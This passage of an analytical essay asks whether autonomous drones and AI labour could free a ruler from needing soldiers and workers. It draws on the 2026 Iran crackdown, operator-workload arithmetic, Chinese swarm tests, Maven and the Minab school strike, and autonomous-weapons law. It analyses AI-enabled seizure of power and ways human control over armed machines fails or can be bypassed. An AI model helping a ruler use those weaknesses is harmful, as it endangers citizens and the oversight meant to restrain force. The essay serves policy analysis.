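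By then the Iranian government was also pursuing people individually. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) drew on more than 75 interviews and described forced confessions on television, repeated executions and thousands of detentions. Investigators accused a 21-year-old student, who had already spent days in jail for filming protests, of taking part in an official's killing. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of an Iranian woman in Istanbul over the daughter's Instagram posts. Many Iranians told Reuters that people tempted to protest were too afraid to do so.

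Iran is good evidence that a government can survive killing thousands of protesters, but much weaker evidence that indiscriminate force is enough by itself, because months of selective repression followed. That repression needed interrogators, judges and people who knew which families to pressure. The war also makes the later lack of protest hard to interpret, since people may have stayed off the streets because of the bombing.

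The Iranian government did all this with human forces. If some of them refused to shoot, too few did so to stop the massacre. A ruler with a large, ideologically committed force like the Revolutionary Guards may gain little from replacing it with machines, but one who depends on conscripts could gain a lot.

### Backfire without soldiers

Hannah Arendt, on whom Finlay draws, argued in *On Violence* (1970) that power belongs to a group and disappears when the group does. She thought only robot soldiers could free a tyrant from needing people to carry out his violence, because with them one man might destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

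She was describing one of several ways repression can backfire. The people enforcing it may refuse to go on, members of the elite may desert the ruler, strikes may stop the economy, foreign states may react, and more people may join the protest. The dispute about crude force depends on how much of the damage to the ruler comes from the enforcers and how much from everyone else. Fully loyal machines would end refusals by soldiers, but oil workers could still strike.

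The historical record cannot show how much autonomous forces would help a ruler, because every case involved human forces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 rulers ordered massacres and 40 of them fell, 30 of those after their soldiers had defected. Machines would not necessarily have saved all 30, because some might still have fallen to a strike or a palace coup a few weeks later. With machines, the number of rulers who fell could have been anywhere between 10 and 40, or higher if the machines had malfunctioned or killed more people than frightened soldiers would have.

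Members of the elite would still have reasons to desert, since an indiscriminate massacre in the capital might kill a minister's daughter. But their desertion would do the ruler less harm. A general who changes sides in a human army may bring 10,000 soldiers with him, but he would bring none if his troops were machines loyal to the ruler. Soldiers' refusal to shoot also shows the elite that the ruler is losing support. Once Bangladesh's army had refused, officials and business owners had little reason to stay loyal to Sheikh Hasina. If no soldiers can refuse, each minister has to guess whether the others are ready to leave.

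Forethought expects that a ruler with sufficiently advanced AI could eventually replace even his closest allies. If his allies see this coming, they have a motive to move against him while he still needs them. Automation could therefore put a ruler in more danger at first, before it makes him safer.

### Could AI workers break a strike?

Sharp's argument relies heavily on a ruler's need for other people's work. An occupier or domestic ruler who wants a country's resources needs labourers, farmers, technicians and transport workers to produce and move them. Soldiers can force people back to a factory, but they will find it harder to make an engineer solve a problem he would prefer not to solve.

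Forethought suggests that strikes and civil disobedience after a coup might be ineffective because AI could do the strikers' jobs. It is referring to AI systems that surpass the best human experts, and robots that can do manual work. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once production has grown. Low cost alone doesn't show that strikes would fail, because the robots would also have to be good enough to repair a burst water main or look after a patient.

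The claim is plausible for the AI that Forethought describes, but a ruler could automate his police long before such AI exists. Running a country's ports, power stations and hospitals takes far more kinds of skill than driving people out of a square. In the years between, a general strike might be his opponents' most powerful remaining weapon. Indiscriminate force would even help the strike, because bus drivers and nurses who are afraid to go outside can't work.

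Partial automation would make strikes easier to break, but they could still do damage. Suppose a country needs 10,000 people to keep its electricity running, and AI replaces 9,000 of them. The remaining 1,000 could still cause a blackout if their jobs were essential, but the ruler would need to bribe, threaten or guard only those 1,000 people.

The ruler's source of income also matters. Forethought warns that a government living on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as some oil-rich governments do now. Such a government could tolerate a long strike by shopkeepers and teachers, but not one by the people who keep the data centres running, just as the Shah could not do without his oil workers.

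### What foreign governments do

Automating a security force would do little to stop other countries from reacting to indiscriminate violence. In 2011, American, British and French forces began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's army about a month after protests started in Libya, and he was dead by October. An automated force could make some rulers more vulnerable to foreign pressure, because they would have to import chips, spare parts or AI models from countries that might stop selling them.

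Foreign reactions are hard to count on, though. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026), a press release issued six months after the January massacres, said the international community had still taken no meaningful action to bring those responsible to justice. The United States and Israel attacked Iran seven weeks after the killings, but the killings were probably not their main reason, because both countries had also bombed Iran in June 2025, when there had been no such massacre. Foreign states can also keep a ruler in power, as Iran and Russia did for Assad.

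### Whether more people come

A massacre makes some people angry enough to join a protest and frightens others into staying away, so the next crowd may be larger or smaller. In a hypothetical case, machines kill 100 of the 20,000 people in a square, and each death brings 50 friends, relatives and outraged strangers to the next protest, or 5,000 newcomers in all. About 18,900 people will come next time if 30 per cent of the survivors are too frightened to return, but about 20,900 will come if only 20 per cent are. A small change in the share of survivors who are frightened away can therefore determine whether a movement shrinks or grows.

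Machines could increase the fear by removing the hope that the troops will change sides, which is one reason people go back to a square after a massacre. Without that hope, many might decide that another march would only get them killed. Some of the anger would remain, and the united crowd that Reicher and Stott describe would have even less reason to restrain its violent members.

A larger crowd would also put less pressure on a ruler with machines than on one with soldiers. A soldier facing 200,000 people may conclude that the government has lost public support, or see a relative among them. For a force of machines, a larger crowd mainly means covering more people with the same batteries and ammunition. The crowd could still overwhelm a small force by filling more streets than it can hold, but it would have to defeat the machines physically rather than persuade them to give up.

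The ruler would also lose an excuse. He can blame a massacre by soldiers on a lieutenant who panicked. If machines did the killing, he has to admit either that he ordered it, which makes him responsible for every death, or that his machines don't work properly, from which the next crowd would learn that they might fail. If some machines then stopped in front of the cameras, and the share of people too frightened to return fell from 30 to 20 per cent, the protests in this example would start growing again.

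## How far human operators lower the demand

A ruler who doubts his machines can keep a few people in charge of them. He might put 50 loyal operators in a control room and let them decide when to use gas, whom to pursue and, if authority was disputed, whose orders to believe. The machines would fly, watch and carry out the operators' decisions, and would not have to work out for themselves whom to obey. How much this lowers the demand on the machines depends on what the operators do and how long they have to do it.

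### Approval, veto and rules set in advance

Suppose a drone over a square classifies a man as armed and is ready to drop gas on him.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends an operator the picture and waits for his decision. The operator may notice that the drone has mistaken an umbrella for a rifle, that gas is too much for one man with a stick, or that the suspect is one of the ruler's own plain-clothes police. He has no time limit, but the suspect may leave before he decides. He probably won't catch an armed man whom the drone has missed, because nothing prompts him to look.

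If the operator only has a veto, the drone announces each action and goes ahead unless he stops it within, say, ten seconds. He can catch the same mistakes if he is watching. But if he needs five seconds to judge each picture and three drones announce an action at the same moment, the third will act before he has looked at its picture.

Operators can also set rules in advance for where and how long the drones may operate, what kind of target they may engage and how much force they may use. They have days to think and can prevent mistakes they foresee, such as a zone that includes a hospital. Human Rights Watch counts such limits as part of meaningful human control, along with operators who understand the system and can intervene.

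| | Approval of each action | Veto | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes people can catch | Wrong targets and excessive force, if the machine asks | Wrong targets and excessive force, if someone is watching | Mistakes they can foresee |
| Time for each decision | As long as the situation allows | Seconds | Days, but before the event |
| If the operators stop responding | The machine does nothing | The machine acts | The machine acts within its limits |

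A ruler who fears an idle force more than a brutal one will prefer the veto. None of these arrangements does much to protect him from a machine that is turned against him, because an intruder who controls a drone can skip the request for permission. Requiring approval would stop the drone only if a separate lock kept its weapon from firing until an operator released the lock.

### Eighteen seconds for each decision

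A ruler with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 operators on duty if each operator controls one drone, but only 50 if each controls 200. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one console staffed day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The ruler therefore has to employ about 42,000 operators in the first case and 210 in the second.

If each drone needs one decision an hour, an operator with 200 drones has 18 seconds for each decision (3,600 seconds ÷ 200). That may be enough time to see whether a street is empty, but hardly enough to find out who started a fight.

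In practice he has to be faster than that, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes him *s* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before he starts on a request as

*s*² ÷ [2 × (18 − *s*)] seconds.

If an operator takes 9 seconds over each decision, drones wait 4.5 seconds on average. At 15 seconds per decision, the average wait is about 38 seconds, and at 17 it is almost two and a half minutes. At 18 seconds, the operator never catches up. Waits would be longer in an uprising than when requests arrive at random, because many drones might send requests at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. If each drone needed a decision every ten minutes, the operator would have only three seconds per decision.

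A ruler could give his operators more time by letting the drones handle the easy cases. If the drones referred only one decision in ten, each operator would have three minutes per decision. The drones would then need less judgement than if they worked alone, but they would still need enough to recognise which cases were hard. A drone that misidentified an umbrella as a rifle with high confidence would not refer the decision, and its confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

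### What one soldier controlled in the Chinese tests

The figure of 200 drones comes from a test run by a university affiliated with the Chinese military. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) reported that Chinese state television showed what it described as one soldier controlling more than 200 drones in January 2026. According to NDTV, the drones could fly in formation and divide tasks using their own algorithms. Particle.news' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier* adds that each launch vehicle carried 48 fixed-wing aircraft, so the swarm needed at least five vehicles. It also reports that nobody had independently verified the claims.

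The soldier apparently supervised a group that organised itself. The reports don't describe the soldier steering 200 aircraft or approving 200 separate attacks, which would be very different. The swarm's tasks were reconnaissance and strikes on several targets, and it had no crowd to deal with. Fixed-wing aircraft also generally can't hover over a crossroads.

A newer system's command vehicle can reportedly manage up to 96 drones. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, state television compared this to one person flying 100 kites on a single string. If the comparison is accurate, the operator may not be able to redirect one drone easily without moving the others.

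The United States provides better evidence that a small staff can do the work of a large one. Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir, gathers intelligence from many sources and suggests targets, which people then review. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The exercises involved finding an enemy's forces, and it is much harder to tell who counts as a target in a protest. Still, they suggest that a ruler could do without a great many people and not have to let machines make any important decision alone.

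### Fewer people, each with more power

A ruler can choose 210 operators much more carefully than 42,000. The operators also work indoors, so protesters can't bring them food and argue with them for three days, as students did with Chen Guang's unit in Beijing in 1989.

But with 50 operators instead of 10,000, each one who refuses removes 2 per cent of the force instead of 0.01 per cent. If each of the 50 has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The ruler could cope with one refusal by giving that operator's 200 drones to a colleague, who would then have nine seconds for each decision. If half the operators refused, everyone left would have nine seconds. Colleagues in one room may also persuade one another, so the refusals might not be independent.

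An operator who changes sides is especially dangerous because he may take 200 armed drones with him. Requiring two people to approve each action would guard against this, but it would require twice the staff or leave half as much time for each decision.

Operators could also resist without refusing, as the soldiers in Seoul did in 2024 by carrying out their task passively. An operator who took 30 seconds over each request would answer only 120 of the 200 he received each hour, and could say he was being careful. Soldiers can hide this kind of delay quite well, but a control room could record every response time, so the ruler might notice. Even then, the ruler would have few trained replacements during an uprising.

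### When jamming cuts the link

Operators help only while their decisions reach the machines. If mutinous troops jam the radio link, each drone must either stop or act without an operator, and someone has to make that choice before the crisis begins.

Engineers in Ukraine have partly solved this with autonomous terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target, and the drone follows it by itself over the last few hundred metres, even if it loses its link to the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. DroneXL reports a kill rate of over 70 per cent for an AI drone programme in Ukraine run by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

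The operator still chooses the target, and the machine only has to track it for a short time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds. That delay matters little if the target is a tank, but in the same time a man in a crowd may drop his stick and raise his hands, or walk 35 metres and disappear behind someone in a similar jacket.

Finding new targets without a person is much harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The newspaper also cited Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since then, but the Ukrainian companies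 that spoke to the newspaper still wanted a person to control the final strike.

Terminal guidance covers a loss of contact lasting seconds, while a mutinous regiment might jam signals in a city centre for days. The developers of the Chinese swarm claim, according to 3DTested, that its drones can keep cooperating after they lose contact with the operator. A ruler with such drones would not lose control of the square when the link failed, but he would be relying on decisions made by the drones, which he had hired the operators to avoid.

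Many drones in Ukraine now trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so the operator keeps control. In a city, though, 10,000 such cables could catch on lamp posts and trees.

### The school in Minab

Human approval can also become a formality even when the link is working. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, reported at least 175 dead and said the US military had fired the missile because of a "targeting error".

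Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on interviews with officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. A wall apparently separated it from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings, but American databases still listed the site as military. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

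AI's role in the school strike is disputed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target list over many years, and said that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command had trusted its recommendations too much. Some had reportedly expected the software to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added a function to Maven for rechecking the intelligence behind a target.

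The two accounts agree that people had failed to correct the outdated record. They differ on whether Maven helped carry the mistake into that day's list, and whether trust in the software kept anyone from checking again. Nobody has shown that Maven ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision, but that is his own assessment. The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long they spent on it or what Maven showed them. By 23 October the Pentagon had not published its findings.

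The reviewers were working quickly. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had raised the number of targets the system could process in a day from about 1,000 to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check them was declining. One person reviewing 5,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 17 seconds for each, almost the same as the operator with 200 drones. The Pentagon has many reviewers, and planners probably examined the Minab site in the day or two before the attack, so this calculation does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

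Speed was only part of the problem, since a reviewer with a whole afternoon could still have approved the strike if he had looked only at the outdated database. People catch a machine's mistakes when they have information it lacks. Operators who saw only a drone's video and its label for each person would have little else to check the labels against. A ruler whose records were out of date might attack a building his own guards had moved into the month before.

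Lawfare argues that the US military had earlier been working to prevent mistakes like the Minab strike. Under President Biden, the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. By the time of the strike, according to Erfan, fewer than 20 remained, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school. A ruler cutting his staff to 50 would also be tempted to remove the people who slow things down.

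He might still want an operator who approves everything, so that he again had somebody to blame for a massacre.

### Would a law bind him?

For more than a decade, governments have discussed making human control compulsory. In November 2026, talks in Geneva between the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that decisions required consensus, which let Russia block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, a month after the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The countries eventually agreed to have experts report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the rules the experts propose could be binding or optional.

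Even a binding agreement might not cover protests, because the countries agreed to work on an instrument under international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict and generally does not apply to police facing a crowd. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers law enforcement and bans autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants countries to make decisions by vote, so that no single country can block the negotiations.

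The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to civilian police, and a defence secretary could rewrite it.

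Guariglia (2026) warns in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many American lawmakers and residents are realising that no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is slightly too sweeping, since North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015. But local rules can change quickly. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

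A directive on how to use his drones won't stop a president who is prepared to close parliament by force. The legal scholar Michael Dorf describes a milder version of this problem in Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*. He thinks autonomous weapons would probably violate international law under present conditions, so the Pentagon's contract wording, "any lawful purpose", should already have excluded them. He concludes that Anthropic wanted explicit exceptions because it rightly didn't trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly.

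Laws can still make a difference if a ruler later decides to break them. If a country bans its police from owning armed drones, a ruler who wants 10,000 of them has to obtain them and find people to maintain them, and his opponents may notice. If the law only restricts how the police use drones, they already have the drones, and he can quickly ignore the law. An operator also has a better reason to refuse an order that is plainly illegal, and may also fear prosecution for obeying it.

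Requiring human control is a weaker safeguard against a dictator than it sounds, because he could comply with it. Fifty loyal operators who understood the system and approved every shot might fully satisfy the rule. Such rules are meant to prevent machine errors, but the danger here is that the people in control intend what the machines do.

A limit on the number of drones per operator would address the problem more directly. DroneXL predicted that a Western government would propose one. At ten drones per operator, a force of 10,000 drones would need 1,000 operators on duty and about 4,200 on the payroll, any of whom might refuse orders. A ruler could break the limit during a crisis by giving each operator 200 drones, but only if the software allowed it and the operators could cope with a workload they had never practised.
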